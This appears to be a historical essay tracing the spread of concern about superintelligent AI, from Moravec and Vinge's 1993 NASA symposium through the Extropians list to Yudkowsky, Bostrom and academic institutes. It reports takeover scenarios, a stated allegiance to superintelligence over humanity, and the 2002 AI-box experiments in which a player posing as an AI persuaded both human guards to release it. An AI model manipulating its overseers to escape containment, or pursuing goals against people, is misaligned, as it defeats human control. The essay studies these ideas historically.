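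In this account, machines would run the companies and do the research after 2050. Industry would move into space and leave the Earth as a nature preserve for people. Anyone bored with retirement could have his mind moved into a machine by much the same operation Moravec had described in *Analog*.

In his workshop paper, "Pigs in Cyberspace", he explained why that escape would probably fail. Robots spreading through space would use matter more and more efficiently, he argued, until nearly all of it was computing. He estimated that a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings would take 10<sup>18</sup> bits. The solar system has about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms, so if every hundred atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities of a million people each. But minds in this world would have to earn their memory and computing time, and those that earned too little would shrink and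 disappear. A transferred human would be like a man in a heavy diving suit among "acrobatic dolphins", because he would use memory and computing time to simulate a body that nobody else needed.

To compete, he would replace his simulated body, then his senses, then his inner habits of thought with better programs bought from the AIs. What remained might be wonderful, but Moravec wrote that it could "in no sense be considered any longer human." If market competition is as harsh as Moravec assumed, people could join the machines only by ceasing to be human. If it is milder, a rich mind could keep its simulated body as a luxury, as people now keep gardens, and with room for 10<sup>30</sup> cities, this might be cheap.

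He ended by suggesting that superminds would sometimes replay human history in full detail, and that the present moment was "almost certainly" one of those replays. The second claim requires that the replays happen and far outnumber the original, and he gave no evidence for either.

Millis's notes on the discussion record better criticism than most of these ideas had received in print. Participants asked why a practically immortal mind would keep any instinct to compete. Somebody suggested that a collective of minds might bog down like a bureaucracy. Others thought machines able to produce their own pleasure might become addicted to it and leave everyone else alone. Participants also wondered whether killing someone who had a backup copy would still be murder. The objection about competition was the most important, because both of Moravec's papers depend on competition.

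Vinge's workshop produced much less. According to the summary, the sculptor Rob Fisher described using computers to model his work, and Vinge agreed that this was an example of people and machines cooperating. Two Lewis employees then raised the growth of the internet and the danger that some people would have access to information while others did not. The summary mentions the Cleveland Freenet, a local computer network, but no discussion of extinction or control, though it may leave something out.

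### Carol Stoker's question

The four keynote speakers sat on a panel about robots, virtual reality and the future of humanity. Landis asked what purpose machines would have once they were smarter than people. "Competing against each other," Moravec said. Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said competing against us, and Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

Moravec expected companies to automate everything from the factory floor to the president's office. They would still pay taxes, which would support people in retirement. At first the companies would want people's money. Later they would compete for territory in space, and dealings with people would become a tiny part of their business. He did not say who would make them keep paying taxes then.

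Krueger did not see why machines would compete, since they have no drive to reproduce. He suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless somebody programmed them otherwise. Moravec answered that whichever company expanded fastest would dominate, whatever the others wanted. Vinge added that the first successful robots would probably come from people with a motive to make them competitive. Vinge's reply is more convincing because it relies only on how businesses already behave.

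Toward the end, Landis asked how to get new technologies into use, or, as he put it, how to get from where we are to where we want to be. The men talked for some time about research grants and the Japanese economy. Then Stoker asked, if people were going to build machines within 50 years that would put them out of business, "is that where we want to be?"

Krueger said people would always invent new tasks for themselves. He also said there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go", which summarizes Vinge's argument about competition. Stoker told him they were on a collision course. He answered that people had already conceded many things to machines and animals. He said it might once have been upsetting that an ox was stronger than a man, or that a calculator was better at arithmetic, but it hadn't hurt anyone much.

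Moravec went further and called civilized life unnatural. He said people were suited to tribes of about 200, and robots could let them live like hunter-gatherers again, off land that produced more than they had ever dreamed of. Stoker asked whether hunter-gatherers really had much free time, and Landis said anthropologists thought so. She tried once more, asking what people would do with infinite free time if the machines were better at everything. Moravec replied, "They just become part of the landscape."

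Neither Krueger nor Moravec answered Stoker's objection. People own oxen and calculators, which are each better than people at only one thing. Stoker was asking about machines that are better at everything and might not have owners. Such machines might also run companies and make plans, which a landscape does not do. Both men replied as though the only danger was boredom or hurt pride. Stoker had also asked whether people wanted this future, not whether they could put up with it.

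The transcript has nothing from Vinge on the question, though his reaction would have been the most interesting, given how dark parts of his paper were. Landis then asked each panelist to name one technology they wished for, and Vinge chose cheap transport to low Earth orbit.

### How the paper left Ohio

The symposium also brought together people from the nanotechnology and space circles, which still mixed in 1993. J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University contributed "Utility Fog", a nanotechnology paper about a material made of tiny robots. Vinge brought up Drexler's work on the panel, and another contributor designed space habitats for 12,000 people. These connections don't show that Hall or anyone else there first learned of the singularity from Vinge.

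The paper reached a wider public through Stewart Brand, who was guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, the successor to *CoEvolution Quarterly*, while its regular editor, Howard Rheingold, finished a book. Brand asked Vinge to write about the singularity for that issue. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, then revised it and sent it in. It missed Brand's issue and appeared in the winter 1993 issue, followed by reviews of Vinge's novels and then an article by William Calvin, "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition". The rest of the issue was mostly about child abuse, schools and corporations.

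Brand wrote in his introduction that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. Nine of the thirty references in the NASA version are stories or novels. Brand meant his remark as praise, but these references would have put off many university readers.

The revision was lighter and more assertive than the original. In the Ohio paper, Vinge had written "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change". The magazine printed "We are on the edge of change". He cut the passages on the Meta-Golden Rule and the nightmare of an internet that wakes up. Both had slowed the argument, but in both he had also considered how superhuman minds might treat people.

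Vinge let anyone reproduce or translate the whole of *The Coming Technological Singularity* in any medium, as long as the copy kept the notice granting permission. The magazine version had similar terms for noncommercial use. In 1993 this was a considerable advantage over a journal article, since a reader with an internet connection could post the paper without asking a publisher. Moravec's web pages at Carnegie Mellon carried the magazine version. Jan Kučera translated the paper into Czech as *Singularita* (1998), and a Czech university has used the translation as course material. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil republished the paper as *What is the Singularity?* (1993). In 2013 an academic publisher, Wiley, included the paper in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

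*Whole Earth Review* and Vinge's own web page carried Good's argument to new readers, since both versions of Vinge's paper include Good's paragraph with its condition that the machine be docile. Clarke had dropped that condition in *Playboy*. Vinge follows it directly with a reason to doubt that it could hold.

Brand continued to spread the idea, giving it a chapter in his book *The Clock of the Long Now*. In that chapter, *The Singularity*, he wrote that a good metaphor hides distractions, "such as how good something is supposed to be for you". That may be an advantage for a trend-watcher, but it hides the main point from someone worried about extinction. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* later summarized a talk in which Vinge discussed how the singularity might fail to happen. Vinge began by saying that he still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome.

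### What the NASA name added

A volunteer committee invited Vinge, a novelist, to the symposium, which was held at a hotel, and NASA printed his paper. The credit to NASA appears at the top of Vinge's own copy of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the Czech translation, and the version that the AI news site The Decoder published decades later. A reader who found the paper online would naturally overestimate how seriously the agency had taken the subject.

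The NASA label probably helped the paper reach readers who would have ignored a science fiction writer's website. But it seems to have mattered little to the most important step, Brand's invitation to Vinge. Brand had been thinking about the singularity since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, and he invited Vinge before he knew that the symposium paper existed. More practically, NASA gave Vinge an occasion to write out the argument at length, with references, ten years after his short column in *Omni*, and kept the paper in a permanent public archive.

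The label did not lead academics to take up the idea either. The economist Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one topic critically. He invited 34 people to comment, including Calvin and Nick Bostrom. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Hanson then opened the discussion to everyone for two weeks that September, on the Extropians' mailing list.

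## How did the Extropians turn speculation into sustained argument, and then into institutions?

The mailing list on which Hanson held his discussion had grown out of a small magazine. Max O'Connor studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the 1980s and was one of the first people in England to promote cryonics. He then moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate. There he and another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started *Extropy*. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), they made 50 copies of the first issue in the late summer of 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. O'Connor renamed himself Max More, as a reminder to keep improving.

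### The magazine and its politics

*Extropy* covered life extension, space exploration and increased intelligence, the three goals Timothy Leary had promoted to L5's members, and added machine intelligence and the copying of minds into computers. By 1997 it had several thousand subscribers and was about to move to the web. Superintelligent machines were only one of its interests. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a notice to subscribers, lists the magazine's topics, including anti-aging drugs, artificial wombs and how to abolish income tax, with machine intelligence near the end.

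In the early 1990s More summed up the philosophy in five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, traces spontaneous order, the idea that free people dealing with one another would produce a better order than a state could, to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. More later replaced this principle with the milder "open society". Hughes dates the revision to 2000, but version 3.0 of More's *The Extropian Principles* carries a 1998 copyright date. Even after this change, 56 percent of respondents to a 2002 poll of members called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80 percent of respondents were men, and more than half were under 30.

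These politics made some remedies hard to discuss. In October 1997 a subscriber asked, in a thread on the history of transhumanism, whether someone could be an Extropian while believing that only a world dictatorship could prevent a nanotechnological disaster. This was awkward because the Extropian principles treated both technical progress and freedom from the state as good, and gave no guidance for cases where one endangered the other. Hughes reports that people on the list occasionally raised possible catastrophes, but others generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth the risk.

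More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 and held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in the spring of 1994. Moravec gave the main speech, on how robots would inevitably replace people, and Drexler spoke too. The journalist Ed Regis attended and wrote about the group in *Wired* that October. He opened with the Extropians' special handshake and portrayed them as cheerful eccentrics. Hughes thinks the article greatly increased the group's visibility. It also brought critics. In 1996 the *Wired* contributor Paulina Borsook debated More on the magazine's website and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. Even so, More told the list that he had met quite a few fans at the magazine's anniversary party in January 1997.

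Moravec made the harshest prediction of anyone in this circle. In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked him what robots would mean for society and the economy. Moravec replied, in an answer Goertzel quotes, that human choices were beside the point because robots would leave humanity behind "like the second stage of a rocket." Goertzel knew several Extropians and liked some of them, but he could not reconcile that prediction with More's promise that the superior beings of the future would be benevolent.

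### What survives of the mailing list

The list began in 1991. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thinks it was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and recalls that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He describes the quality of such lists as "varied (putting it mildly)", but thinks the best discussions were far ahead of anything in print. As a regular participant, he is a good witness to what people discussed but a less neutral judge of its quality.

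Traffic on the Extropians list varied widely. In one week ending in early June 1994, 21 people posted 24 messages. By August 2000 the archive of *Extropians* held 1,633 messages for a single month, about 53 a day. The 1994 figures survive because Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics*, forwarded them to the Cypherpunks, a list for people who wanted to protect privacy with encryption, and joked that things had gone quiet since "Tim" left. He probably meant Tim May, whom *True Names* had inspired. The two groups overlapped a good deal. Whitaker (1994), in *Pre-Extro I conference party*, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house the night before the Sunnyvale conference.

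Most of the early record is missing. Subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private, and publishing them now would require permission from everyone involved. Collectors of the posts disagree about when the private period ended. Some say 1998, but public archives also contain messages from 1996 and 1997. So nobody can say who first raised the dangers of superintelligence on the list, or how its members reacted to Vinge's paper when it came out in 1993. An argument that first appears in the public archives in 1996 may be several years older.

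### Arguments from 1996

In September 1996 Dan Clemmensen and Hanson argued about what a superintelligence would want. Clemmensen had written a web page that April, *Paths to the Singularity*, about how one might come into being. He predicted that a superintelligence would squeeze its own mass into a neutron star to think faster, and would not send probes into space. It would think so quickly that any benefit from a probe would seem impossibly remote, and it could use the probe's mass for computing instead.

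Hanson replied that Clemmensen was assuming "some natural discount rate, determined by the computer hardware," and said he did not see why one should exist. A discount rate measures how much less a benefit is worth to someone who has to wait for it. Hanson was right that thinking speed does not determine a mind's discount rate. A very fast mind that cared about the distant future could send the probe and do something else for what felt like a million years. If speed does not determine a machine's goals, other mental abilities may not either.

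In the same thread, Clemmensen predicted that a superintelligence would design better hardware and software for itself in "a rapid feedback process". His words survive in Hanson's September 23 reply. Clemmensen argued that people understood computers much better than they understood the world economy, had improved them enormously, and already used them to design new ones. But the last point also counts against him, because engineers had been using computers to design computers for decades without causing runaway improvement.

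Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, took the argument further that November. He said the essence of the singularity was that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity." Hanson had answered that it depends on how much harder inventing them becomes as the being gets smarter. Good's 1965 paragraph had left this question open, and Yudkowsky and Hanson were still arguing about it fifteen years later.

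In December a subscriber calling himself Twirlip of Greymist, after a character in a Vinge novel, doubted that intelligence could keep rising without limit. He wrote from the address that Damien Sullivan, a critic of Yudkowsky's, used two years later. Yudkowsky replied that smartness covers what someone finds obvious, what he can invent and what he can comprehend. He thought that the highest minds would use concepts that human brains could only simulate "through billions of years of labor". Twirlip took this as a concession. He argued that if a person could eventually simulate those concepts, the difference was one of time and memory, like the difference between an old computer and a new one. That is a fair point about what people could understand in principle, but it would not help anyone who had to deal with such a mind in real time.

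Yudkowsky was already impatient with all this talk. That November a businessman praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, and members of the list discussed introducing themselves to him but didn't. Yudkowsky wrote to him, complaining that "the concept of actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them. Earlier that year he had written an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, urging people to bring about the singularity as soon as possible.

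### Hanson's exchange of 1998

Hanson invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler to comment on Vinge's singularity, but none of them was among the thirteen who did. Most of the replies came from science fiction writers and regulars on the list.

Vinge had suggested that the world might be transformed within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or even a day or two. He called this a hard takeoff, and a gradual change a soft one. Hanson thought many people came to expect a hard takeoff by imagining an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter. In this scenario, each success makes the engineer faster, and the task stays equally difficult.

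Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each one makes the engineer 1 percent faster. The steps get shorter, and an infinite number of them fit into 101 years. But if each step is also 1 percent harder than the last, every step takes a year, and intelligence grows by a steady 1 percent a year. If each step is 2 percent harder, progress slows, and the hundredth step takes more than two and a half years.

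Hanson thought tasks usually get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most useful ideas early, and each further year eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up. For decades, computers had made chip designers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at much the same pace because the designs had become more difficult too.

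He also argued from economics that smarter or faster thinking lowers the cost of certain kinds of production, and that a single fall in costs causes a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth. This is sound for one improvement, but Vinge and Yudkowsky were predicting a long series of them, each helping to produce the next. The example of chips also has a weakness, since human engineers still did part of the work and their brains were not getting faster. A process in which machines did all the work would not have that limit.

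Max More had a different doubt, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that human cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not produced anything smarter, so he saw no reason for a human-level machine to do it quickly. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and persuade slower people to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved.

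Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, questioned whether any one group could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He pointed out that the United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from building them. To secure an unbeatable lead, a group would have to detect every rival project and be willing to suppress it, even at the risk of a desperate counterattack. The nuclear comparison is useful for a slow takeoff but less reassuring for one that lasts days, because the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up.

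Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, defended the idea of a fast change. He argued that computers had not yet affected growth much because their combined power was still tiny beside that of all human brains, but that it would be far greater in a few decades. Hanson answered that if Finney was right, the economy might double every two years, but he was not sure that would be fast enough for Vinge's story. An economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty, so even Hanson, the cautious economist, was describing a change that most people would find overwhelming.

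Vinge had written that the world after the singularity was "unknowable", and Hanson complained that the word had become a mental block that stopped intelligent people from thinking any further. Vinge weakened the claim, saying only that future progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, which Hanson found hard to object to. On speed, Vinge mostly repeated that machines could run simulations faster than brains. In mid-September he still rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. He thought the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software.

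He hoped he was wrong about the speed. A soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer", he wrote. He described a hard takeoff in which two countries race to build a military superintelligence, each spying on the other, until both take enormous chances in the final hours. He thought that might be "a real extinction event".

Hanson had hoped that focusing on Vinge's claims would produce a proper debate, but he gave up on September 16. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, having decided that Vinge mainly meant big changes would follow once there were superhumans. Yudkowsky had told him that a real debate needed a specific model of how the change would happen. He supplied one in *Singularity Analysis*, a long web page based on his own design for a "seed AI", a program that starts well below human level and rewrites its own code. On September 18 Hanson asked why, if so many experts expected a sudden singularity,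 he could find no coherent analysis that had been through an editor. The question was useful because the list's members could exchange arguments and replies within a day, but nobody was responsible for making them finish those arguments. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their book collects both rounds.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

Yudkowsky began his comment for Hanson by warning readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He said he would side with superintelligences "if it comes down to Us or Them," though he did not know whether they would improve people or take them apart for their atoms.

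He justified this by arguing that nobody knows what is ultimately good, so the best thing to do in the meantime is to create minds better able to find out. If morality is a matter of truth, he argued, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it. He thought that if it killed people, it would have reasons they would accept if they were clever enough. For the same reason, he thought it dangerous to give a machine fixed goals. A machine told to serve humans might come to misread "serve" or "humans". He preferred one that worked out its goals by reasoning and would become inactive if the reasoning failed.

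Bostrom, then a graduate student in philosophy in London, disagreed in his own comment. He saw no reason for a superintelligence to abandon its goals for worthier ones. Its goal could be to turn the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches". But he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, and he expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake.

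So in September 1998 both men were fairly optimistic, for incompatible reasons. Yudkowsky relied on the machine to find the right goal, and Bostrom relied on the builders to choose it. They argued about this on the list over the following months:

- On December 4, Bostrom rejected Yudkowsky's premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He did not see why a rational debate about morality had to start from it.
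- On December 6, Yudkowsky answered a message in which Bostrom had written, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." Bostrom pointed to very intelligent people who were also very wicked. Yudkowsky had admitted that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem".
- On December 7, Bostrom separated understanding a morality from following it. A superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good", he thought, but its builders would still have to define a moral system and build it in.
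- On February 25, 1999, Yudkowsky said that he could write an AI with no initial goals, and that it was simplest to leave them out. Two days later Bostrom replied that intelligent behavior means "smart, purposeful action", which requires a purpose.
- On March 27, Bostrom answered another subscriber, Billy Brown, who couldn't believe that a superintelligence would care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked why not, if more atoms would leave it better off.

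Bostrom had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's hope depended on there being a morality that any mind could discover, and on a mind obeying that morality once it had discovered it. He gave little support for the second claim. In *Comparative AI disasters*, posted on February 26, he described how his design and one based on Bostrom's approach might each go wrong, and he gave Bostrom's machine the fixed goal of maximizing joy. His own safeguard assumed that faulty reasoning would leave his machine with no goal, but such reasoning might just as easily leave it with a bad one.

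These short messages contain early versions of ideas that researchers still use. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources. He had used both arguments on the list by the spring of 1999.

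### Bill Joy's alternative

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had taken his picture of the future largely from Moravec, Drexler and Ray Kurzweil, whom the Extropians also read and admired. Unlike the Extropians, he argued that people should give up research on the most dangerous uses of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because machines or organisms that copy themselves could get out of control.

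He repeated the call that October at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Kurzweil and Moravec also spoke. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), the speakers mostly took smarter machines for granted and argued about whether the machines would obey people or destroy them. Joy said that nobody would want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in the garage "when they have a bad day." The comparison explains the danger well, but it is open to Drexler's 1986 objection that AI and nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials for governments to control.

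The roboticist Raj Reddy said the predictions would not come true because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities, but he was wrong about the spending. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought the villain was more often a person than a misbehaving computer.

The Extropians treated Joy as an opponent. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist married to Max More, announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend new technology against people she called neo-Luddites. Hughes quotes a report that listed Joy as a target, along with Greenpeace and the Green Party. Joy had reached far more people with the worry than the mailing list had, but he did not found an organization to work on it.

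### Yudkowsky's institute and his change of mind

Three months after Joy's essay, on July 27, 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Goertzel traces the institute to discussions on a second mailing list, which Yudkowsky had started for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. Its founders wanted to build a superintelligence rather than prevent one. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute said on its tax forms that its main purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

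In his comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky recalled that reading Vinge's *True Names* had shown him what his life's work would be. This is direct testimony that someone who later acted on the idea got it from Vinge's fiction. The mailing list therefore gave him people to argue with and a first audience, but not the idea itself.

He gradually came to think that superintelligence might kill people, and the documents do not give a single date for the change. In February 1999 he still wanted to leave goals out. By July 2000 the word "Friendly" was in the institute's purpose, so its founders had accepted that they should design an AI's attitude to people. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long plan for doing this. Burden and colleagues report that he now expected the first self-modifying AI to have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and that he seemed to think people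 could still control such a machine if they made it friendly. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so his turn from optimism to alarm probably came between 2001 and 2003. The institute changed more slowly, keeping its original purpose until 2006. Burden and colleagues could not say exactly when it stopped trying to build an AI and concentrated on safety.

It is clearer why Yudkowsky changed his mind than when. In blog posts from 2008, he blamed his younger self for assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would automatically do what was right. He still believed in a rapid takeoff. He had once expected it to bring a quick end to the world's problems, because he thought a superintelligence would be good. Once he dropped that assumption, a rapid takeoff meant that people would have no time to correct a machine with the wrong goals. Bostrom had made the crucial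 objection in December 1998, although the posts do not prove that it eventually persuaded Yudkowsky.

In 2002 Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. He played the AI in two typed conversations, in March and July, and a different volunteer played the guard each time. Both guards let him out, even though he had only ordinary human intelligence. He kept the conversations secret, and two volunteers are a small sample, but the result supports Vinge's claim that a prisoner can escape through what he says.

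### Bostrom's way into the universities

Unlike Yudkowsky, who worked outside the universities, Bostrom tried to bring the subject into them. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", published in a futures journal in 1998, he argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He put the brain's computing power between 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which was Moravec's figure, and 10<sup>17</sup>. Computers were improving so fast that the higher figure put the date when the hardware would be ready only ten to fifteen years later. Bostrom hoped the software could be developed by copying how the brain learns.

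Bostrom also wanted an organization with a better reputation than the Extropians had. On October 30, 1997, he told the list that he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan a transhumanist association in Britain. They founded the World Transhumanist Association early in 1998. Hughes dates the founding to 1997, but that fits the planning better. The association welcomed people of all political views and started a journal. Bostrom later wrote that one aim was to develop an academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier groups.

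In an early essay, *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom argued that philosophers had often looked after young fields until they could become sciences of their own, and that philosophy should now lend "her old cradle to this newest infant", the study of humanity's long-term future. The suggestion was practical, since a philosopher can work on a question without a laboratory or an agreed method. It suited Bostrom, who taught at Yale from 2000 and then held a research fellowship at Oxford.

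Academics took up the idea over the next twelve years. In 2002 he published a paper on threats to human survival, including badly designed superintelligence, in the journal his association had started. In a 2003 paper he replaced the park benches with paperclips, describing a machine that turns the Earth into a factory for making them, and he no longer treated such a mistake as hard to imagine. He founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes as a dense meditation on artificial intelligence that became a best-seller.

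## Would the concern have reached universities without these networks?

People who knew one another from a mailing list brought the worry about superintelligent machines into a university nine years before *Superintelligence* became a best-seller. The worry might have reached universities without them, because several professors had already had the idea independently of the Extropians and space advocates.

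### The case that universities needed them

The founders of both early institutes came out of these networks. In May 2000, at a Foresight Institute gathering, Yudkowsky talked with Atkins and Stoeckel about starting what became the Singularity Institute. Oxford's institute also began with a conversation, though nobody is now sure which one. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research about the future at Oxford, and Bostrom heard about it from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement. The journalist Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, repeats the institute's legend that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner by explaining the risk of human extinction. In 2005 Martin gave more than £70 million, then the largest gift in Oxford's history, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years.

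Bostrom hired people he knew, including Sandberg, a fellow Extropian who started in January 2006, and Drexler, another early recruit. Ough credits four senior researchers with setting the institute's tone, and describes three of them, Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler, as Extropians. The fourth, Toby Ord, came by a different route. He had read Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also pay to save a distant one, and he helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted people able to work where there was "not yet a very clear methodology", and years on the Extropian list were good preparation for that.

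In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) recalls that his field had always wanted to build human-level or superhuman machines but gave "little or no consideration" to what would happen if it succeeded. Even in 2010, he writes, the people who had begun to think superhuman AI might be dangerous were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers."

This is strong evidence about who did the work, but Ough's account also weakens the case. Martin's money and Savulescu's tip came from outside the mailing list. For about its first five years, the Oxford institute treated the worry as a secondary subject and mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, including a project on cognitive enhancement with European Union funding. It turned to AI in earnest only in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance quickly, and *Superintelligence* started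 as one chapter of a planned book on catastrophes. If progress in machine learning made the worry urgent to Bostrom's staff, it could have done the same for people elsewhere.

### People who reached the idea on their own

The fear of machines taking over is easy to think of. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of self-copying machines, it is the most prominent theme in early writing about such machines, from Samuel Butler and George Eliot to Karel Čapek's robot play of 1921 and the pulp magazines. John W. Campbell, the editor who later told Vinge that nobody could write about a superhuman hero, wrote stories in the 1930s about machines that redesign themselves faster and faster. But most of these writers treated the process as inevitable. Of those the chapter covers, only Čapek gave much thought to whether people could control how robots reproduce.

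Muehlhauser defended his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, partly by saying it could help people estimate "how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk". A commenter objected that he had cherry-picked by leaving out all the intelligent skeptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples from before 1993 and got none. The objection still has some force, because a list of people who had an idea can show that several of them found it independently, but not how many others considered it and saw no reason to write about it.

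Joseph Weizenbaum is the best-known case from inside a leading AI department. At MIT he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not serve as judges or therapists even if they could do the work, because their intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He also quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that human criticism of a machine may come too late to matter, in a chapter on programs that had grown too large for anyone to understand.

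That quotation shows that part of the worry passed from one MIT professor to another without help from the space movement or the counterculture. But Weizenbaum took up only the loss of understanding. He feared that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves and come to think of themselves as machines. He did not try to work out how anyone could control a machine cleverer than its makers. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", titled his review of Weizenbaum's book "An Unreasonable Book". Other AI researchers could see how they might be received if they raised such questions.

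Stanisław Lem, the Polish science fiction writer, worked far from the Californian networks. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of speculation about technology, he borrowed the idea of an "intelligence amplifier" from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby. He imagined societies handing their affairs to a machine whose workings nobody could follow, and which might steer people without their noticing or intending them any harm. Later, in *Golem XIV*, he invented a military supercomputer that loses interest in war and lectures humans on philosophy.

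Lem published *Summa Technologiae* a year before Good's paper, so he can't have taken the idea from it. But he had been reading Wiener and Ashby, as had many people in the West, so he was not entirely independent. He also couldn't have influenced British or American universities much, because there was no complete English translation of the book until 2013.

### A question from a campus novel

The most important independent case is the textbook that trained much of the next generation. Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell traces the question to *Small World*, a comic novel by David Lodge. He had read some of Lodge's books because his parents sold their house in Birmingham to him. In the novel, a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what follows if everyone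 agrees with them. They are dismayed, because they have thought only about winning the argument. Russell realized he could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question.

In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview with the website Edge, Russell described his view in 1994 as "a fairly balanced picture". He said the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusions. Good, Vinge and Drexler do not appear in his story. He told it more than twenty years later, but it is strange enough that he is unlikely to have made it up to hide a debt to the Extropians.

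The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2003, was blunter. Its chapter *Philosophical Foundations* lists six things that might go wrong with AI. The first five are job losses, too much or too little leisure, and the loss of people's sense of being unique, of privacy and of accountability. The sixth is that "the success of AI might mean the end of the human race." By then the textbook also discussed Moravec's operation for replacing a brain piece by piece, though as a puzzle about consciousness. Russell and Norvig credited the philosopher Clark Glymour with introducing that thought experiment in the mid-1970s.

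So a professor, Russell, did find the question on his own and put it to students, but little came of it for a long time. He became convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream only by 2013, eighteen years after he had asked what would happen if AI succeeded.

Another university case from the 1990s is less useful as evidence of independence because the networks were well represented in it. In March 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired a workshop at Tufts University. According to Bryson and Kime's *Just Another Artifact*, the participants discussed a world in which machines made every critical decision and inevitably concluded that humanity was not worth supporting. The participants included Minsky, Moravec and Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Whole Earth Review*.

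Two years later Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines*. His former colleague Mark Bishop recalls him predicting that robots, which already had the brain power of an insect, would soon have that of a cat and then of a human, at which point the nightmare of the *Terminator* films could become real. Moravec had presented a very similar series of animals in Ohio in 1993, but the resemblance is the only connection between the two.

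### What happened after each discovery

Wiener, Weizenbaum, Lem and Warwick all reached some version of the worry, but none of them started an institute to work on it. Good asked for an association and did not get one. Russell founded a research center at Berkeley in 2016, eleven years after Bostrom founded his institute. It received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, so even this center relied partly on a movement that had grown up around people at Bostrom's institute.

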